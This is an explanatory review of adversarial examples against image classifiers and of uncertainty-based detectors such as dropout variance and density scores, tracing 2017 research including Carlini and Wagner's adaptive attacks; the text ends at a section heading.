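# Adaptive attacks on uncertainty-based detection of adversarial examples

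## Adversarial examples, detectors and measures of uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker makes tiny changes to the pixels of a photograph. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier assigns it to the wrong class. Some defences try to train networks to classify such inputs correctly. Others leave the classifier alone and add a detector, which flags or rejects suspicious inputs. Some detectors measure how uncertain the model is about an input, for instance by running a randomised version of the network several times and comparing the outputs, and reject the input if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

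An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an input that the model misclassifies with low measured uncertainty. This is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and optimised to defeat it. Researchers have disputed since 2017 how well uncertainty-based detection withstands such attacks. Much of the dispute depends on exactly how an attack searches and what a detector computes.

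### Distortion and the attacker's goal

A neural-network classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and practitioners often read that probability as the model's confidence.

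Calling a change slight requires a measure of its size, or distortion, and two measures dominate this literature. L2 distortion is the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered input, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. L-infinity distortion is the largest change to any single value. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing every one of them by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distortion of 0.01 and an L2 distortion of about 0.55. Changing just one number by 0.55 gives the same L2 distortion but an L-infinity distortion 55 times as large. Neither measure matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledged in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

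An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the model must predict a specific class $t$ that the attacker chose in advance.

### How the attacks search

Training a network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss function on fixed data, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The usual loss is the cross-entropy $J(x, y)$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$ for input $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss.

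The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, so the L-infinity distortion is $\epsilon$. To explain why such a crude step works, Goodfellow and his co-authors started with a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. The distortion stays at $\epsilon$, but the change in output grows with $n$, which is in the thousands for images. They argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

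A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may be a bad guide a little further on. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\}$$

Clipping moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to the edge of the permitted range and keeps the result a valid image. In the targeted version, the attacker changes the image to lower the loss for the target class. Kurakin and his co-authors compared the methods on all 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, using Google's Inception v3 network. The one-step method halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, but accuracy then barely changed until $\epsilon$ was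 large enough to damage the image visibly. The iterative attack aimed at the least likely class made the network misclassify most images at a relatively small $\epsilon$.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the general form of this procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined a set of allowed changes around the original input and framed the attack as a search for the highest loss within that set. After each gradient step, PGD projects the input back onto the set; for an L-infinity limit, projection is the same as clipping. They started the search from random points inside the set, and for several images they repeated it 100,000 times. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions than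 PGD does. However, their evidence concerns the classification loss. An attacker who must also get past a detector optimises a different function, which may not be as easy to maximise.

PGD fixes a limit on distortion and looks for the worst input within it. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 asks instead how small a change will suffice. For a target class $t$, its L2 version solves

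$$\text{minimise} \quad \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

with

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second is a hinge loss on the logits, which falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the highest other logit and stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. The attacker can therefore use $\kappa$ to control how confident the misclassification will be. If the highest other logit is 7 and the target's is 4, the loss is 3, and gradient descent reduces it by closing the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the two logits are equal, so the search turns to reducing distortion and ends with an image that the network only just assigns to the target. With $\kappa = 5$, the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 5, which makes the target class $e^5$, or about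 148, times as probable as the next most likely class.

The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, distortion dominates and the predicted class never changes. If it is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the target class and settles on an image further from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by binary search, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote the altered image as $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$ and optimised over $w$, which can take any value.

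Carlini and Wagner traced much of the attack's strength to using logits instead of probabilities. They compared seven loss functions and found a threefold difference in distortion, with cross-entropy, the most common choice in earlier work, doing worst. This difference arises because the softmax is almost flat where the network is confident. For a loss built on the softmax output, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and about $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large by the end. Logits change at a fairly steady rate along the same path, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

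### Detectors and the attackers they face

A threshold detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of natural, unaltered inputs it flags. Lowering $\tau$ raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as $\tau$ varies. Many papers report only the area under this curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen natural input. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for a score no better than chance.

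A detector's true positive rate means little without its false positive rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a detector by Metzen and colleagues that uses activations from a network's inner layers. It caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Against Carlini and Wagner's own L2 attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. At those rates, if 100 inputs in 100,000 were adversarial, the detector would flag 81 of them along with about 28,000 benign inputs. The drop from 99% also shows that an ROC curve describes a detector's performance against a particular attack, so a near-perfect area under the curve for one attack is no evidence of how well the detector will handle another.

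Some work on uncertainty evaluates the classifier and detector together. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) had the model predict when its uncertainty was at or below a threshold $\tau$ and reject the input otherwise. They measured accuracy on the accepted inputs over a range of thresholds, then averaged the results to get the average selective accuracy. This metric rises when the detector rejects inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and falls when the classifier gets most of the accepted inputs wrong.

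How well a detector does depends above all on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner sorted attackers into three groups, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues:

- A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the classifier alone.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which type of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.
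- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the type and the parameters, and can compute gradients through classifier and detector alike.

Testing against a zero-knowledge attacker is the minimum, since a detector that fails this test will also fail against attackers who know more. With perfect knowledge, the attacker writes a new loss function that rewards both misclassification and a low detector score. Carlini and Wagner stress that the choice of this function can decide whether the attack works. With limited knowledge, the attacker trains a substitute of the same type on other data, attacks the substitute, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to succeed on another. Transfer requires more distortion than a direct attack. Carlini and Wagner trained two undefended networks on separate halves of MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits, and used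 adversarial examples made for one to attack the other. They succeeded 98% of the time with a mean L2 distortion of 5.1, whereas a direct attack on an undefended network needed about 2.05.

### Why softmax confidence is a poor warning

The uncertainty score that takes the least computation is the highest softmax probability, which the classifier already outputs. A detector flags an input when this probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used this score to look for ordinary errors and inputs unlike the training data, but described the raw probability as a misleading proxy for confidence on its own.

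Against adversarial examples the score fails more directly, because networks often misclassify them with high confidence even when the attacker hasn't tried to raise it. Goodfellow and colleagues ran their one-step attack on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network on CIFAR-10, at $\epsilon = 0.1$, misclassified 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Training on adversarial examples made the MNIST network err much less often, but its average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81.4%. In the field's best-known illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change with $\epsilon = 0.007$. A detector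 that rejects low-confidence predictions would be more likely to reject the original photograph than the altered one. An attacker who wants high confidence can get it by raising $\kappa$.

This reflects a more general defect. A network with fixed weights gives one set of logits for each input, and the softmax turns any large gap between them into near-certainty, whether or not the training data supported that gap. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates this with a two-class problem in which a fitted function, extended far beyond the data, yields a probability of 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version of it under a mild condition on the weights. Networks built from ReLU units, the most common type, divide the input space into finitely many regions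 and compute a linear function (plus a constant) within each. As $\alpha$ grows, almost any input multiplied by $\alpha$ eventually enters one region and stays there. The gaps between its logits then grow in proportion to $\alpha$ and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1, so a rule that rejects low-confidence outputs cannot catch such inputs.

The theorem does not account for adversarial examples, which lie close to natural images, and Hein and colleagues treat the two problems as related but different. They also note that it does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Changing the network can also remove the effect. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an additional output class keeps confidence in the original classes from growing arbitrarily high far from the data.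 A narrower point still applies to detection: a softmax probability from a single network does not include uncertainty about the network's weights.

### Measuring disagreement between networks

A Bayesian neural network represents that doubt with a probability distribution over weights. One starts with a prior $p(\omega)$ over the weights $\omega$ and updates it on the training data $D$ to obtain the posterior,

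$$p(\omega \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \omega)\, p(\omega)}{p(D)}$$

which gives high probability to weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. A prediction then averages over all the networks that the posterior allows:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega$$

The sampled networks should agree where the data constrain the weights well. Elsewhere they can differ, and their disagreement signals uncertainty in a way that a single network's output cannot.

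Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network of useful size. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the exact posterior given enough time, works in practice only for models with up to a few hundred thousand parameters, according to Feng and colleagues. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior as closely as it can. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout, a widespread training technique, amounts to a form of variational inference. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training to prevent overfitting, and engineers normally disable it afterwards. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same input through the network $T$ times with different units switched off, and treats each pass as a sample from an approximate posterior. A network that already uses dropout needs no new training, which explains much of the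 method's appeal for detection.

Let $p_t$ be the list of class probabilities from pass $t$, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these lists over all $T$ passes. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out the main quantities that one can compute from them. Predictive entropy, or total uncertainty, is the entropy of the average prediction:

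$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_c \bar{p}_c \log_2 \bar{p}_c$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and for two classes the maximum is 1 bit, at equal probabilities. Expected entropy takes the entropy of each pass first and averages afterwards:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Mutual information is the difference:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Mutual information measures how much one would learn about the weights by being told the true label of $x$. If all sampled networks make the same prediction, the label gives no evidence for some of them over others, and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is the epistemic part of the total uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Expected entropy estimates the other part, aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be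 a 1 or a 7. Networks trained on enough data will all split their probability between the two, so predictive entropy is high and mutual information low. A detector that used predictive entropy would reject this harmless digit.

Dropout variance asks the same question as mutual information in a simpler way. In the form that Carlini and Wagner give, it is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|p_t\|^2 - \|\bar{p}\|^2$$

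where $\|p\|^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities. This equals the variance of each class probability across the passes, summed over the classes. Smith and Gal average over classes instead, which divides the score by the number of classes and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. They also showed that the variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, which suggests why the two tend to behave alike.

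### Four passes through a two-class network

Suppose a network distinguishes two classes, and a detector runs it four times on the same input with dropout on. In the first case, the passes give class one probabilities of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05. The average is 0.5, so predictive entropy is 1 bit, the maximum. Each pass is nearly certain, with an entropy of about 0.29 bits. Mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, about 0.71 bits. The variance is the sum of squares for each pass, $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, minus that for the average prediction, $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, which gives 0.405 (0.2025 with Smith and Gal's averaging). The table compares this case with two in which the passes agree.

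| Class-one probability in the four passes | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits | 0.405 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0 |

Unlike predictive entropy, mutual information and dropout variance can distinguish networks that contradict one another from networks that all give the same uncertain prediction. None of the measures uses the true label, so none can distinguish four passes that assign 0.95 to the right class from four that assign 0.95 to the wrong one. An attacker facing any of these detectors therefore tries to produce the predictions in the bottom row of the table, with class one as the wrong answer.

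The attacker does not need a separate plan for each measure, because pushing the average probability of one class towards 1 limits them all. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, since expected entropy is never negative. Dropout variance cannot exceed $1 - \|\bar{p}\|^2$, where $\bar{p}$ is the vector of average class probabilities. If the attacker raises the average probability of a wrong class to 0.99 in a two-class problem, mutual information can be at most 0.08 bits and dropout variance at most 0.02, whatever the individual passes predict. Smith and Gal add that ordinary attacks already tend to lower predictive entropy, since they raise the probability of one class.

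A zero-knowledge attacker typically works on the network with dropout switched off. An input that gives this fixed network 99% confidence in the wrong class may still make the randomised copies produced by dropout disagree, and the detector can pick up that disagreement. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) predicts in its appendix that model uncertainty will rise on adversarial images because they lie far from the training data. An attacker who knows about the dropout passes can include them in the search by averaging over many random copies of the network.

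## 2017: the first detectors built on predictive uncertainty

In 2017, several groups tested whether a Bayesian model's uncertainty rises on adversarial images, and one group built a detector based on it. They started from the geometry of image space, where almost every arrangement of pixels looks like static and natural images, such as handwritten digits, occupy a tiny part. Researchers usually picture that part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Each class has its own region of the surface, called a submanifold.

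Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, argued that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Other researchers had shown that moving an image along the manifold can turn it into a genuine member of another class, changing its true label. An adversarial change does not alter the true label, so they inferred that it must push the image off the manifold, where a Bayesian model's prediction should be uncertain. They illustrated this with a Gaussian process, which puts a probability distribution over functions instead of network weights. It keeps only the functions that pass through the training points, and their spread elsewhere is the model's uncertainty.

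The inference has a gap because Feinman and his co-authors' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 17.4% of natural test images. These images are on the manifold by definition, so an attack might also find a wrong prediction without leaving it. They called the off-manifold claim an assumption. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, noted that some attacks keep the image near the manifold by minimizing the change. The claim about Bayesian models is also open to doubt, because an approximate posterior may be confident where there is no training data.

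### How Feinman and colleagues' detector works

Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 3 so that the network classifies it as an 8. Feinman and his co-authors distinguished three places where the altered image could lie:

- far from the genuine 8s;
- near the genuine 8s and near the network's decision boundary between 3 and 8;
- near the genuine 8s but far from the boundary, for instance in a pocket of the region that the 8s occupy.

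If an image has been altered so that a network labels it an 8, measuring its distance from real 8s should expose it when it is far from them, but helps little when it is close. For close images, "Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts" uses dropout, running the network several times with random units switched off. Near a decision boundary, switching off units can easily flip the prediction, so the passes should disagree. An image in a pocket among the 8s is the hardest to detect, because it is close to them and the passes may also agree on it.

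The uncertainty score is the dropout variance over 50 passes, with a dropout rate of 0.5. The distance score is a kernel density estimate, which adds up how close the input is to each training image of its predicted class. Feinman and his co-authors computed it from the activations of the network's last hidden layer, where they expected the classes to form simpler shapes than in pixel space. If $\phi(x)$ stands for these activations and $X_t$ for the training images of the predicted class $t$, the score is

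$$\hat{K}(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image at distance $\sigma$ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001. The score is therefore high only if the input has close neighbours in its predicted class, and a low score counts as suspicious.

A logistic regression then combines the two scores into a probability that the input is adversarial. To train it, Feinman and his co-authors attacked every correctly classified training image with the same attacks they later used for testing. This training step makes the combined detector depend on the attacks they chose, although they described their method as oblivious to the attack algorithm.

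### What the experiments measured

They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They used the fast gradient sign method and two versions of Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack. One version stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps that took the image well past the decision boundary. They also used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which repeatedly changes the pair of pixels that most favours a target class, and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible.

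For each adversarial image, they made a noisy counterpart with a random change of similar size. For the gradient sign and iterative attacks, they added Gaussian noise with the same average L2 distortion. For the other two, they set as many random pixels as the attack had changed to their minimum or maximum value. The detector had to accept these noisy images along with the natural ones. This made the test harder, because a detector that flagged every altered image would produce a false positive on each noisy one.

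The table's uncertainty columns give the share of adversarial images that had higher dropout variance than the images they were made from. The other columns give the area under the ROC curve for the combined detector.

| Attack | Uncertainty rose, MNIST | Uncertainty rose, CIFAR-10 | Combined, MNIST | Combined, CIFAR-10 | Combined, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 92.2% | 74.7% | 90.57% | 72.23% | 89.04% |
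| Iterative, stopped at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 97.23% | 81.05% | 82.12% |
| Iterative, run past the boundary | 60.7% | 4.0% | 82.06% | 95.41% | 99.91% |
| Saliency map | 98.7% | 93.5% | 98.13% | 91.52% | 91.34% |
| Carlini and Wagner, few pixels | 98.5% | 92.9% | 97.94% | 92.17% | 92.82% |
| All attacks together | | | 92.59% | 85.54% | 90.20% |

The paper's headline range of 85 to 93% comes from the bottom row, where the figure for MNIST is 92.6%. The figures for uncertainty alone compare each adversarial input with its original, which a detector in use would not have, so they are not detection rates. Feinman and his co-authors also plotted ROC curves for a detector that used only uncertainty. The combined detector did better, but they did not report the areas under the curves for the single scores.

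Uncertainty performed worst against the iterative attack that kept running after crossing the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this attack raised the dropout variance of only 4.0% of images. An attacker could therefore get low uncertainty without targeting the detector, just by running a standard attack for longer. The density score made up for this weakness, since it fell for 98.8% of images.

### Uncertainty without the density score

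Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, reran both scores on the same three datasets and reported the area under the ROC curve for each score separately. They trained their own networks and fitted a separate logistic regression for each attack. On SVHN, the area for dropout uncertainty alone was between 84% and 91% for all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 70.53% for the one-step gradient attack to 97.32% for the iterative attack that continued past the decision boundary.

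The MNIST results varied much more between attacks. Uncertainty alone scored 91.55% against the iterative attack that stopped at the boundary and 71.30% against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack. It scored only 32.37% against the one-step attack and 25.46% against the iterative attack that ran past the boundary, both worse than chance. Density contributed most of the detection performance on this dataset. Against the optimisation attack, density alone scored 95.15%, and adding uncertainty raised that to only 95.35%. The one-step result is hard to reconcile with Feinman and colleagues' finding that uncertainty rose on 92.2% of MNIST images under a similar attack. The two groups used different networks, and the signal may depend heavily on such choices.

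Ma and his co-authors also trained an uncertainty detector on one-step examples from CIFAR-10 and tested it on examples that the iterative attack had pushed past the boundary. The area under the ROC curve was 2.65%, so the detector rated almost all the adversarial images as less suspicious than the normal and noisy ones. A detector trained on the iterative examples themselves had scored 97.32%. The two areas add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the detectors differed only in the sign of the learned weight. The higher-scoring detector had probably learned to treat low uncertainty as a sign of an attack, the reverse of the original hypothesis.

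Ma and colleagues suggest that the attack's 50 steps move an image so far past the boundary that switching off half of its representation no longer changes the prediction much. These images resemble the pocket case, in which the altered 3 is near the 8s and far from the boundary.

### Li and Gal's dropout networks

Li and Gal sought better uncertainty estimates from dropout and used adversarial images as one of their tests. Standard dropout training, like many variational methods, tends to underestimate uncertainty. It penalises the approximate posterior for giving probability to weights that are implausible under the true posterior, but not for missing weights that are plausible under it. The approximation can therefore cover one group of plausible networks and omit the rest.

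Their remedy was to replace the usual measure of mismatch between the two distributions with a family called alpha-divergences. In practice this changes only the training loss. Each training image goes through the network $K$ times with different units switched off. If $q_k$ is the probability that pass $k$ gives to the correct label, the loss for that image, leaving out a penalty on large weights, is

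$$-\frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k^{\alpha}\right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the average of $-\log q_k$, which is the standard variational loss. At $\alpha = 1$ it is the negative logarithm of the average probability. If two passes give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the standard loss is 1.20, but the loss at $\alpha = 1$ is 0.69, the same as if both passes had given 0.5. Standard training therefore penalises disagreement between passes. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss depends only on the average probability, so the network can express more uncertainty through differences between passes.

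For the adversarial test, Li and Gal trained fully connected dropout networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST, using $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1. They compared these with an ordinary network of the same shape and measured predictive entropy over 10 dropout passes. One attack was the fast gradient sign method with step sizes up to 0.5. The ordinary network made confident errors even at a step of 0.2, where the example image still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also made errors, but their entropy kept rising as the step grew, and their accuracy fell less, especially with $\alpha = 1$.

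The other attack pushed every non-zero digit towards class 0 in steps of 0.01. After 40 steps the dropout networks were still fairly uncertain, and where they became confident, the images had come to look like zeros. If this held in general, an attacker could not make the model both wrong and certain without changing what a person sees. However, the evidence comes from one simple attack on one easy dataset, and Li and Gal reported curves and sample images but no detection rate or false positive rate. They called the results initial and asked for much more research. They also interpreted the entropy as epistemic uncertainty, although an image halfway between a 7 and a 0 would have high entropy simply because it is ambiguous.

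Both attacks used gradients of the predicted probabilities and did not account for entropy, so the attacker knew the classifier but not that anyone would check its uncertainty.

### Rawat and colleagues' four Bayesian methods

Dropout is one way to approximate a posterior, and its behaviour might not be typical. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) compared it with three other methods on MNIST. Bayes by Backprop is a variational method that gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution. Probabilistic backpropagation also uses independent Gaussians but updates them one training example at a time. The variational matrix Gaussian method treats each layer's weights as a matrix, which allows correlations between them. The dropout model was a small convolutional network, and the other three were fully connected networks with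 two hidden layers.

Rawat and his co-authors drew 100 samples per prediction and measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio. The variation ratio is the share of samples that disagree with the most common prediction, so it is 0.1 if 90 of the 100 samples predict an 8.

Their attack was a one-step gradient sign method that used the average prediction of 100 sampled networks. If $p_i$ is the probability that network $i$ gives the true class and $J_i$ is its cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss on the average prediction is

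$$\frac{\sum_i p_i \nabla_x J_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has nine times the weight of one that gives it 0.1, so the attack step concentrates on networks that still classify the image correctly. Accuracy fell quickly for all four methods, while all three uncertainty measures rose well above their values on ordinary test images. Rawat and colleagues also made adversarial images on a separately trained convolutional network. These transferred easily to the Bayesian models, and uncertainty again increased with the strength of the attack. They published these results as plots, without detection rates.

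The attacker in the direct test knew the classifier in detail, including how to sample networks from it. But the attack had no term for uncertainty, so the test was zero-knowledge with respect to the detector. The attack was also untargeted, so it lowered the probability of the true class without steering the sampled networks towards the same wrong class. Networks that predict different wrong classes produce the disagreement that a detector measures.

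Rawat and his co-authors found that random Gaussian noise raised uncertainty in much the same way as the attack. They took this as support for the idea that Bayesian networks treat adversarial images as lying away from the training data. The similarity is a problem for a detector that must accept noisy images, as Feinman and colleagues required of theirs, because a score that responds the same way to noise and to attacks cannot separate the two. The comparison also involved large changes to the images, and the plots that look most alike use $\epsilon = 0.5$ for the attack, which is half the range of a pixel.

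Other results in the same study count against the claim that Bayesian networks are uncertain far from the data. Rawat and colleagues generated meaningless images by drawing pixels at random with the same statistics as MNIST. Probabilistic backpropagation made highly confident predictions on them. The dropout network also gave high class probabilities to the random images that preserved the correlations between pixels.

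Two 2017 papers reported similar work on Gaussian processes. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* found that deep networks with a Gaussian process on top appeared more robust to adversarial examples. *How Wrong Am I?* studied how such examples affect the uncertainty of Gaussian-process models themselves.

### What a test against an unaware attacker can show

Feinman and colleagues' attacker was also unaware of the detector, since all their attacks targeted only the classifier. A test with an unaware attacker can still rule a detector out. When Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density score than their originals. They concluded that a detector that flags low density cannot work on that dataset. Ma and colleagues got a better result with density on CIFAR-10, 91.35% against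 the same family of attack, but they used a different network and tuned the bandwidth $\sigma$ for the best average result.

Dropout variance performed better in Carlini and Wagner's test. It detected 95% of their adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 75% on MNIST, where it had detected 96% of examples from simpler attacks. A detector that passes such a test is somewhat useful against attackers who use published attacks without adapting them.

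Passing such a test does not show that adversarial examples have to be uncertain. Many altered versions of an image will fool a classifier, but an attack returns only one, which depends on its loss function and on when it stops. If the loss ignores dropout variance, it does not steer the attack towards low-variance images. Every example in a test could therefore have high uncertainty even if low-uncertainty adversarial examples were just as close to the original images.

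Changing an attack's ordinary settings can affect how many adversarial examples a detector catches. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) showed this for Ma and colleagues' detector, which uses distances to neighbouring data points instead of uncertainty. Against Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89.17% of the examples with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ at 0. With $\kappa$ at 20 it caught 43.18%, even though it had been trained on the same attack at the same setting. The attacker did not know about the detector in either case, and raised $\kappa$ only to get a more confident misclassification.

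Finding out whether low-uncertainty adversarial examples exist requires searching for them directly. Carlini and Wagner did so in May 2017 and defeated both of Feinman and colleagues' scores. In a study released six months later, Rawat and colleagues recommended Bayesian uncertainty for detection without trying such an attack.

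## 2017: Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout detection

Carlini and Wagner searched for low-uncertainty adversarial examples in a study of ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout and density scores that Feinman and colleagues had published two months earlier. They evaded all ten. Dropout variance was still harder to evade than most of the others, and they described it as the only defence in the study that was "not completely broken". Carlini (2018) repeated the experiments and the verdict in his doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*.

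### The rebuilt detector

Carlini and Wagner computed the dropout variance over 30 passes, after finding that using more than 20 made little difference. Their detector flagged an image if the variance exceeded 0.02. On MNIST it caught 96% of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method and the saliency map attack, with a false positive rate below 1%.

With a threshold of 0.02, one confident disagreement among the 30 passes is enough to get an image flagged. If 29 passes give all their probability to one class and the remaining pass gives all of its probability to another, the variance is $2 \times \frac{1}{30} \times \frac{29}{30}$, or about 0.064, which is more than three times the threshold. An attacker therefore cannot fool most of the dropout networks and ignore the rest.

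The dropout detector caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner found the CIFAR-10 result surprising because most other detectors did worse on that dataset than on MNIST. They gave no false positive rate for CIFAR-10, so the 95% is hard to compare with the MNIST figures.

### A first attempt with an extra class

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack reused a method that had worked on other detectors in the study. The method merges the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose logit is the highest exactly when the detector would flag the input. An ordinary targeted attack on the merged network then has to fool both, because it succeeds only if the target class has a higher logit than every other class, including "adversarial".

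For a classifier with $N$ classes, dropout variance $U(x)$ and threshold $\tau$, the logits of the merged network are

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{if } i \leq N \\ (1 + U(x) - \tau) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{if } i = N + 1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 10 and $\tau$ is 0.02. If the variance is 0.12, the adversarial class has a logit of $1.10 \times 10 = 11$, so the classifier labels the input adversarial. If the variance is 0.01, the logit is 9.9, and the input gets an ordinary label.

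Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack on $G$, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples. They attributed the failure to the detector's variance score, which depends on softmax probabilities rather than logits. Its gradient therefore varies enormously during the search, and no single value of the constant $c$ works throughout. The softmax-based losses they had rejected in 2016 had the same problem.

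Suppose there are two classes, and 29 of 30 dropout passes give the target class a probability of almost exactly 1, while the last pass gives the original class a logit 10 higher than the target's. The variance is 0.064, and the attacker can lower it only by changing the last pass's prediction. Narrowing that gap from 10 logits to 9 reduces the variance by about 0.00001, while narrowing it from 1 to 0 reduces it by about 0.018, some 1,800 times as much. The gradient of the variance is therefore almost zero when the last pass strongly favors the original class, even though that pass is the reason the detector flags the image.

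### Attacking many dropout networks at once

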